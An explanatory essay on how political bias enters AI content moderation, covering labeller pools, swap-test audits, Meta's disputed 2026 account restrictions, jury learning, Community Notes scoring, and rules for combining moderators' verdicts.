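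| A policy that bans all the insults | No errors | All 100 violations missed |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. A platform that judged its model against the labellers' answers could truthfully report that the model made no mistakes.

The politically balanced raters in the Twitter study and the cross-party vote in Community Notes reduce this problem, because no single camp supplies the answers, but they don't remove it. A balanced panel can still reach unequal verdicts on equivalent posts, as in the earlier example of false headlines. A cross-party vote misses every violation that only one side recognises. And a model that perfectly followed a one-sided policy would pass any check against that policy.

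Even when everyone agrees on which posts are acceptable, a model can have unequal false positive rates without treating comparable posts differently. If side A's acceptable posts are blunter than side B's, more of them will score just above the threshold, even if the model gives equally blunt posts the same score.

An analysis of the 2024 US election shows how much results can depend on the tool that produces them. In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to find which campaign issues attracted the most hostility. They ran 726,566 posts from X through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 15.2% as toxic, mostly for harassment. A small language model, Llama 3.2-3B, sorted the posts by political leaning. The moderation tool flagged 18.9% of the left-leaning posts and 21.4% of the right-leaning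 ones.

These figures could mean that the right was slightly more hostile or that the tool leans. If the tool catches 90% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 6% of acceptable ones on both sides, then about 15.4% of left-leaning posts and 18.3% of right-leaning posts were toxic. But the figures would be the same if 15% of posts on each side were toxic and the tool still caught 90% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.4% of acceptable left-leaning posts and 9.3% of acceptable right-leaning ones.

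To choose between these readings, someone would have to judge a sample of the posts without using the tool, and other people might dispute those judgments. The political sorting could also affect the result. Cao and colleagues picked an American model for it because earlier research had suggested that a model's answers vary with the political setting where it was built. The same concern applies to a tool that measures toxicity. A second toxicity tool would help check the result, though two tools trained on similar labels could lean the same way.

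### Swapping the party or group in a post

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by testing pairs of posts that differ only in their target, such as "Republicans are idiots" and "Democrats are idiots", and checking whether the model gives both the same verdict. They don't have to decide whether either post breaks the rule, only that both should get the same verdict.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs of insults, where each pair aims the same insult at party A and at party B. The model flags both versions of 300 pairs and neither version of 620. In the remaining 80 pairs, it flags only the insult to party A in 60 and only the insult to party B in 20. It therefore flags 36% of the insults to party A and 32% of those to party B. If the model had no lean, the 80 split pairs should divide roughly evenly, and a division as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen by chance only about once in 100,000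 tests. The evidence may be weaker if many pairs reuse the same sentence with a different adjective, because one quirk of the model could affect them all.

David Rozado used this approach in *Danger in the Machine* (2023) to audit an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation tool. The test sentences made the same derogatory claims about different groups. The tool was more likely to flag claims about liberals than about conservatives, and about women than about men.

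That audit isn't conclusive evidence about the 2024 election figures, because OpenAI had replaced the underlying model by then. But it shows how the tool could have produced the gap. Right-leaning posts presumably insult liberals more often than left-leaning posts do, so a tool that was stricter about insults to liberals would make the right look more toxic.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger test in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with different kinds of statement, and submitted them to seven systems, including OpenAI's moderation tool, Perspective and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, and they disagreed more about some groups than about others. Results for one model therefore don't reliably apply to another, and a platform could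 change how well it protects a group just by switching supplier. Developers have since replaced several of the models tested, so a platform would need to repeat the test on the model it uses now.

Swap tests assume that the two versions deserve the same treatment, which is itself a political judgment. Few people would dispute it for Democrats and Republicans, but it is more controversial for Black and white people, because some people think an insult does more harm when it has a history of violence behind it. A company can deliberately write that view into its policy, as Meta does by banning particular stereotypes about Jews and Dalits. A swap test would detect the resulting difference in treatment but couldn't show whether it was intended.

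Real insults are also harder to swap than invented ones. People on the left might call opponents "fascists" and people on the right might call theirs "groomers", but replacing one word with the other changes the accusation. A model could pass every test with "idiots" and still treat these words very differently. Swap tests also usually use short, artificial sentences, while moderation disputes often involve sarcasm, quotation or a long argument.

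A swap test usually changes whom a post attacks, not who wrote it. To test the effect of the writer's politics, an auditor could keep the post the same and change the profile or earlier messages that the model sees. The auditor needs to compare verdicts as well as scores, because a small gap in scores changes a decision only near the threshold. A model can pass a swap test and still remove many acceptable posts from both sides, so the auditor also needs to check how many it removes overall.

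### Meta's disputed removals in 2026

In October 2026, a Brazilian president, an American protest movement and a US Senate candidate all complained that Meta had restricted their accounts at crucial political moments. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, Fortune). All three were on the left, but three prominent cases are weak evidence of how Meta treats the two sides in general. Meta makes so many decisions that an even-handed system would still make some embarrassing mistakes against each side, and reporters hear mostly about well-known accounts.

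Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition opposed to Donald Trump, for about 90 minutes on October 17, during a national day of protest. A Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Meta said its security systems had detected a tool built on the AI model Claude reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. Fourteen state attorneys general and five Democratic senators have asked Meta to explain, according to IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech*.

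Ten days later, during a rally, Instagram suspended a campaign page for Latino voters run by Angie Nixon, a Democratic Senate candidate in Florida. Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that Instagram's notice cited its rules on "account integrity" and that the page was back by the next morning.

If Meta's explanations are right, these cases have little to do with whether a model has absorbed the majority's opinions. A system that detects suspicious bursts of activity doesn't need to interpret posts. It could still affect the sides unequally, because a movement that organises mass protests online will trigger it more often than one that doesn't. To distinguish this effect from a political leaning, an auditor would have to compare No Kings with right-wing accounts that had similar surges of activity.

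The Brazilian dispute is a better comparison because it involved two candidates in the same election. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring Flávio Bolsonaro. One of its complaints was that Meta's automatic translation had changed comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner to call him a future president. According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

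On October 15, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. It promised to have a person review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors undermined Meta's explanation because they varied by candidate.

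A technical fault that repeatedly restricted one candidate's accounts but spared comparable accounts on the other side would still be a political lean in the sense used here, even if nobody at Meta intended it. The reported messages support the claim that Lula's accounts fared worse, but they don't show whether the cause was the content of the posts, the way the campaign advertised or something else. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, attributed the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to excessive enforcement of fraud rules. That again suggests a cause other than the model's reading of political opinions.

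Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that in November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI systems handled nuance poorly and often removed acceptable content, especially in languages other than English. They also said they couldn't rule out that political considerations had influenced the systems' design. The employees may know things that outsiders don't, but they were anonymous, and their inability to rule out political influence is weak evidence of it.

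The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group documented 210 account takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. Some of the rise could be because more people know about the group and report to it. The published counts don't separate the political sides, and they don't show how many accounts on each side stayed up or how many of the decisions AI made. Meta says most of the Brazilian takedowns followed valid court orders or electoral rules.

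*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson rejecting the accusation of bias: "Any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless." The spokesperson also repeated the figure of 13% fewer mistakes, but that doesn't refute the accusation, because total mistakes can fall while mistakes against one side rise. If human reviewers made 500 mistakes against each side and the AI made 300 against one and 570 against the other, the total would fall by 13%, but mistakes against the second side would rise by 14%.

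The Oversight Board complained that Meta often publishes measures of activity, such as how many accounts it has removed, but none of how well its election enforcement works. Removal totals would not settle the dispute even if Meta divided them by party. Reviewers from different political sides could provide more useful evidence by judging a random sample of political posts and accounts, including those Meta left alone, without knowing what Meta had decided. Meta could then publish its error rates for each side, calculated separately from each reviewer group's judgments, along with the results of swap tests on the models it uses.

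## Ways to change whose judgments count

A platform that finds a political lean in its moderation model can recruit different labellers, train the model to predict each labeller's verdict separately, or act only when people from different sides agree. All three can change verdicts, but someone still has to decide which groups count and how much. Most tests so far have dealt with race and gender, or with tasks other than removing posts, so direct evidence on political lean is scarce.

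### Changing the pool

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026), the largest study of pool composition, is a simulation based on the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which Americans rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The analysis covers 16,221 people and 102,463 comments, with about five ratings per comment. For each comment they saw, people rated its toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether it should stay, whether it should be removed, or whether that depended on the context.

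On comments that divided the raters, women wanted removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%). Asian (39%), Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) raters all wanted removal more often than white raters. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters wanted it slightly more often than other raters (33% against 31%).

To see what such differences do to a platform, Chen and Lee drew teams of 20 moderators from the raters. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, they picked one of those members at random and followed that person's recorded decision. They then measured how much less toxic the remaining comments were in the eyes of each group:

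protection = (average toxicity before − average toxicity after) / average toxicity before

They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix of moderators. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. In pools with few LGB moderators, LGB users' protection was about 10% and other users' about 18%. LGB users' protection matched other users' only when roughly 40% of the moderators were LGB, although LGB people are about 6% of the US population. Black users' protection reached nearly 30% in mostly Black pools, but it was the lowest of any racial group in almost every other pool.

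A pool that matched the US population still left Black and LGB users the least protected. It protected women more than men (17.5% against 14.9%), while a pool that matched Reddit's moderators, three-quarters of whom are men, protected men more than women (15.0% against 12.1%).

Chen and Lee also tried rules that combine several moderators' decisions. Few people had rated the same comment, so they used a model to predict the missing decisions. The table shows women's protection minus men's, in percentage points:

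| Rule for removing a comment | Women are 10% of the pool | Women are 90% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five moderators want it removed | −3.0 | +8.1 |
| At least four of five do | −1.2 | +3.9 |
| Any one of five does | −11.9 | +21.1 |

The make-up of the pool matters most when one vote is enough to remove a comment. Requiring four votes shrinks the gap, but partly because it removes fewer comments, which protects everyone less.

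The simulation probably exaggerates how much small groups gain from having their own moderators. Only 48% of the comments had any rating from a Black person, and about three-quarters of those had just one. When a Black moderator judged a comment with only one such rating, the group's toxicity score was that moderator's own rating. People tend to remove what they find toxic, so protection would rise even if Black raters had nothing else in common. Predicting the missing decisions doesn't fully fix this problem, because Chen and Lee adjusted the predictions to match the pattern in the original ratings. The figures for women are more reliable, because 85% of the comments that any woman rated were rated by at least two.

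Protecting a group from toxic comments can also differ from moderating the way its members want. Black and LGB raters scored comments as more toxic on average, but their demand for removal rose less steeply with toxicity than other people's did. Some of the toxicity left after moderation may be in comments they would have left up.

Chen and Lee varied gender, race and sexual orientation but never party, so their results don't show what a more Republican or Democratic pool would do. They did control for politics when comparing raters, and found that liberals had about 25% lower odds than conservatives of wanting the same comments removed. The difference disappeared once they took toxicity ratings into account, so conservatives seem to have been stricter because they found the comments more toxic. In the survey by Solomon and colleagues, by contrast, Democrats removed more attacks on racial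 and ethnic groups. A pool with more conservatives could therefore be stricter about everyday rudeness and more lenient about those attacks.

### Mixing political sides in small teams

Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) looked at political party in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*. They told crowdworkers that a real website was banning political content and asked them to pick out political posts. The posts came from accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, some aimed at liberals and some at conservatives. Individual workers correctly judged 69 to 73% of the posts aimed at liberals and 83 to 84% of those aimed at conservatives.

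The researchers then combined the answers of teams of two or three workers using a "one-yes" rule, which labels a post political if any member does. Among workers shown Twitter's definition of political content, accuracy rose to 92% for liberal-targeting posts and 94% for conservative-targeting ones, which nearly closed the gap. The odds of a correct answer were more than twice as high for politically mixed teams as for uniform ones.

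These results are hard to trust because the paper's figures conflict. With Twitter's definition, one-yes teams reportedly caught 35% of the political posts and individuals caught 67%, but a one-yes team can't catch fewer posts than its members do. The 35% figure also doesn't fit the reported accuracy of above 90%. If about 38% of the posts were political, as in the full collection, missing 65% of them would by itself make the team wrong on about a quarter of all posts.

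The high accuracy is about what would result from counting a team as right whenever at least one member was right. Two people who are each right 76% of the time would reach 94% that way if their errors were independent. Under that scoring, mixed teams would do better simply because their members make different mistakes. The study is a reason to test mixed teams on real moderation rules, but it is weak evidence that they work.

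### Predicting each labeller's verdict

A developer who can't recruit new people can make better use of the labels already collected. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model to predict each labeller's verdicts separately. One shared part of the model processes the text, and each labeller has their own output layer, trained only on the posts that person judged. The model predicts how every labeller would judge a new post, including labellers who never judged anything like it.

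This can avoid a kind of noise that majority labels create. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase, but a different trio of labellers judges each one. Most of one trio object to the phrase and most of the other don't, so the posts get opposite labels. Each labeller may have been consistent, but a model trained on majority labels can't learn that.

The researchers tested the idea on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts for hate speech, with usually three people labelling each post. The model predicted each of the 18 people's verdicts on a post, and the researchers compared the majority of those predictions with the majority label. Its F1 score was 59.5, against 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. It wrongly flagged fewer posts (59% of its flags were correct, against 50%), but it also caught fewer hateful posts (60% against 69%).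 Training took about 22 minutes instead of 20. On six emotion-detection tasks, neither model was consistently better.

One Gab post asked, "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" A quarter of its labellers called it hate speech. The ordinary classifier flagged it, while the new model predicted that 39% of the labellers would object and did not flag it.

The main benefit may be knowing when people would disagree. The predicted verdicts were much more divided on posts the model got wrong than on posts it got right. A platform could send divided cases to a person, although this would miss a few errors where the predictions were nearly unanimous.

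Taking the majority of 18 predictions is still majority rule, though with a larger panel than the three people who happened to see the post. The difference is that an operator can reweight the labellers after training. This could help minority views, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that a developer who wanted a better score against majority labels could instead drop the labellers who dissent most, leaving those views worse off than before. A model of a named person's opinions about hate speech is also a privacy risk.

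The method needs many labels from each labeller, and a separate layer for each of several thousand labellers could require too much computation. The researchers suggest grouping labellers who tend to agree, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up this approach. These groups could capture political differences without anyone asking labellers how they vote, but they might equally reflect age, religion or carelessness.

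### Letting the operator choose a jury

The Stanford system described earlier, in which forum moderators choose a jury, also predicts individual verdicts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) built it on the same survey that Chen and Lee later used. Most people in that survey rated only about 20 comments, too few to learn a person's views from those ratings alone. The model therefore also uses ratings from similar people, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like. It combines the comment's text with the labeller's identity and group memberships, such as race, gender and politics.

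Stanford HAI gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator reserves eight of the twelve jury seats for parents. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and uses the median of the 100 averages. The spread of those averages shows how much the result depends on which individuals were drawn.

The operator can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose a comment is removed when its average rating is above 1. If six liberal jurors would rate it 1.4 on average and six conservatives 0.4, the jury's average is 0.9 and the comment stays. Replacing one conservative with a liberal raises the average to 0.98, and replacing two raises it to 1.07, which reverses the verdict. If every juror rated a comment 3, no change of seats would matter.

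Jury learning, which predicts each labeller's judgment, was more accurate than predicting one score for everybody. On the 0–4 scale, its average error for a single labeller was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier and 0.81 for a version that knew only people's groups. The group-only version's error suggests that knowing someone's race, gender and party reveals fairly little about how that person will judge a comment. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black labellers, with an error of 1.12, and jury learning reduced that to 0.65.

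The best-known result, that the moderators' juries changed 14% of verdicts, probably has little to do with politics. The 16 of 18 juries that Gordon and colleagues could analyse differed from the original pool mainly in race and gender, and their shares of liberals and conservatives weren't significantly different from the pool's. A strongly partisan jury might change more verdicts, or different ones.

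Predicted jurors may also differ from one another less than real people do. Chen and Lee built a similar model to fill in decisions missing from their data. It predicted individual removal decisions well, but on the most toxic comments it produced differences between groups that were only about half as large as in the real data. None of the six other designs they tried fixed this. If political differences shrink in the same way, an operator who swaps liberal jurors for conservative ones would see less change than the same swap would produce in a real jury.

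Jury learning makes the choice of judges visible, which is an improvement over inheriting the views of whoever labelled the dataset. But the operator still has to decide which jury is fair, and a platform's owner could choose twelve jurors who agree with them. A jury can also include only the kinds of people who labelled the original data, so a forum in Kenya couldn't use this dataset to find out what Kenyans think.

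### Steering a model towards a labeller's ideology

A cheaper approach leaves a language model as it is and adjusts its answers afterwards. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, asked two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to classify tweets as left, centre or right. A language model gives each possible answer a raw score before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers change those scores as follows:

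- new left score = left − s − g/2
- new centre score = centre + μg
- new right score = right + μs − g/2

Here s shifts the answer between left and right, and g moves it from either side towards the centre. Both are calculated from the model's internal representation of the tweet, so they vary from tweet to tweet. The third number, μ, lies between 0 and 1 and limits how much the centre and right scores gain. All of this is learned from examples labelled the way the operator wants.

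As an invented example, suppose the scores are 2.0 for left, 1.0 for centre and 1.5 for right, with s = 0.6, g = 0.2 and μ = 0.5. The new scores are 1.3, 1.1 and 1.7, so the answer changes from left to right. In one of the paper's examples, the label of a tweet calling for stronger border control changed from "left" to "right" in this way.

Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% for Qwen and from 47% to 67% for Llama. Before the adjustment, Qwen labeled almost every tweet left-leaning, so much of its gain could come from correcting that one tendency. Xia and colleagues don't compare their method with simply lowering the "left" score by a fixed amount.

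The paper presents the method as a way to match a particular labeller's ideology but reports no results for individual labellers. It tested how models describe a tweet's politics, not whether the models would remove the tweet. An operator could in principle apply the same adjustment to the labels "violation" and "acceptable", using examples from conservative or liberal labellers. It is not known whether a few hundred examples would capture a person's view of hate speech or only that person's general strictness.

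### Requiring agreement across sides

Community Notes on X uses people's political differences in the scoring itself. Users rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X has published the scoring method, and its basic version predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoint numbers capture which raters tend to like which notes. The program finds the viewpoint numbers that best explain the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. In American data, these numbers largely follow party lines. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the program allows for generous raters and shared viewpoints. The fitting process penalises large note terms more heavily than large viewpoint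 terms, so the program attributes support from one camp mostly to viewpoint. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if its note term reaches about 0.40. X has since added further models and conditions.

An invented example shows why a popular note can fail. Suppose 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10% have −1, the overall mean is 0.3, and the rater terms are zero. Ignoring the penalties, the results are:

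| Note | Average rating from the +1 camp | Average rating from the −1 camp | Average over all raters | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Not shown |
| Cross-party | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Shown |

The one-sided note is more popular overall because the camp that favors it is larger. Adding more raters from that camp would raise the note's average rating but not its note term.

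This kind of scoring leaves most disputes unresolved. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever get one that the public can see, and that this takes 26 hours on average. A missing note doesn't mean that raters found the post accurate, since they may have disagreed or too few may have looked. This is workable on X because a post without a note simply stays up. But a moderation model has to do something with every post, so a platform that used this scoring for removals would also need a rule for posts on which the sides disagree.

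The formula also measures only the main division among raters. If that division is between left and right, a small religious or ethnic group isn't counted as a separate side and, as with a high threshold, depends on outsiders to recognise insults aimed at it. Both sides can also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement proves little.

### Hiding party labels

People in Community Notes write notes alone and disagree when rating them. Juncosa and colleagues tested whether working together would produce better notes. In 2023, they had 432 Democrats and Republicans each write a note on a political post, then paired them to agree on a joint version over chat. Some pairs shared a party and others didn't. Some people could see their partner's party in the chat name, while others saw only "Participant 1" or "Participant 2".

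Three experts, all doctoral students from outside the United States, rated the joint notes 3.4 out of 10 on average and the individual ones 2.9. Some of that gain may come from having a second try, since everyone wrote alone first. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between pairs who knew each other's party and pairs who didn't:

| Who rated the notes | Gain from teamwork, party hidden | Gain from teamwork, party shown |
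|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Democrats | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Republicans | 0.54 | −0.04 |

Showing party labels eliminated most or all of the benefit, for same-party pairs as well as mixed ones. The reason is unclear. Pairs who saw the labels expanded their notes less, but that explained only part of the difference, and their chats weren't measurably more hostile.

Mixed pairs did better than Republican pairs on posts from Republican accounts, with a gain of 0.78 compared with 0.11, but the mix made no clear difference on posts from Democratic accounts. Hiding the labels helped generally. Juncosa and colleagues recommend that platforms match people with different views without revealing anyone's politics. This could also be sensible for labellers who discuss hard cases, but the participants were writing notes rather than deciding on removals, and they were strangers who worked together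 once.

### One post under three rules

Suppose the earlier pool of 60 supporters of party A, 30 of party B and 10 people who support neither judges the invented post that ends "Send them all back". In this example, 39 of A's supporters (65%), 6 of B's (20%) and 6 of the others (60%) flag the post.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 39 + 6 + 6 = 51 flags out of 100 | Remove |
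| Equal weight for each group | (65% + 20% + 60%) / 3 = 48% | Leave up |
| Agreement between A and B | More than half of A's supporters flag it, but only a fifth of B's do | No agreement |

The labellers, their opinions and the written policy are the same in all three rows. In the last row, the result depends on what the platform does when the sides disagree. If it leaves disputed posts up, B's supporters have kept this one online, and if it removes them, A's supporters have taken it down. The platform could instead send the post to a person, but that person would be deciding the cases where politics matters most.

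The rules part ways on posts that split the parties, which are also the posts that lead to accusations of bias.

### The case for and against each rule

Majority rule has a good defence, though researchers who study disagreement among labellers mostly criticise it. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. It doesn't require anyone to sort people into groups or decide how much weight each group deserves. It also tends to correct careless mistakes, as the earlier calculations showed.

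May's proof takes the voters as given, but in moderation a company picks the labellers and users can't vote them out. The proof also requires treating both options alike, which is debatable because many people think removing speech needs a stronger case than leaving it up. A platform that sets its threshold at 0.8 already doesn't meet this requirement.

Even when the pool of raters is representative, a group that is always outnumbered on the same subject loses every time. Gordon and colleagues note that this is why governments often limit majorities with devices such as a second legislative chamber. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, argues that majority voting typically imposes a Western, white and male perspective, although that depends on the pool. In the survey that Chen and Lee used, 72% of the raters were white, but 54% were women.

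Equal weights stop a party from winning just because the company hired more of its supporters. But the operator has to define the groups, and how it defines them can change the verdict. If the operator in the example split A's supporters into two groups with the same opinions, the average would become (65% + 65% + 20% + 60%) / 4 = 52.5%, and the post would come down. Small groups also make the result erratic. Each of the ten unaffiliated people counts six times as much as each of A's supporters, so the score moves by 3.3 points if one of them changes their mind. Equal weights can also reverse a lean rather than remove it, as the earlier example with two insults showed.

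Cross-side agreement has the strongest claim to political legitimacy, since neither party can use it alone to silence the other. It is probably the best of the three for decisions such as suspending a candidate during an election, which are rare and do a lot of harm when wrong. It is less attractive for everyday abuse, because each side can veto the removal of its own supporters' attacks, and the side that posts more borderline abuse gains more from that veto.

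It also does little for people whom neither party reliably protects. Chen and Lee's results have problems, but they suggest that this could include Black and LGB users, whose complaints other moderators often didn't share. Reserving jury seats for the group under attack would give its members more influence, but the operator would then have to defend those seats to users who see the choice as political.
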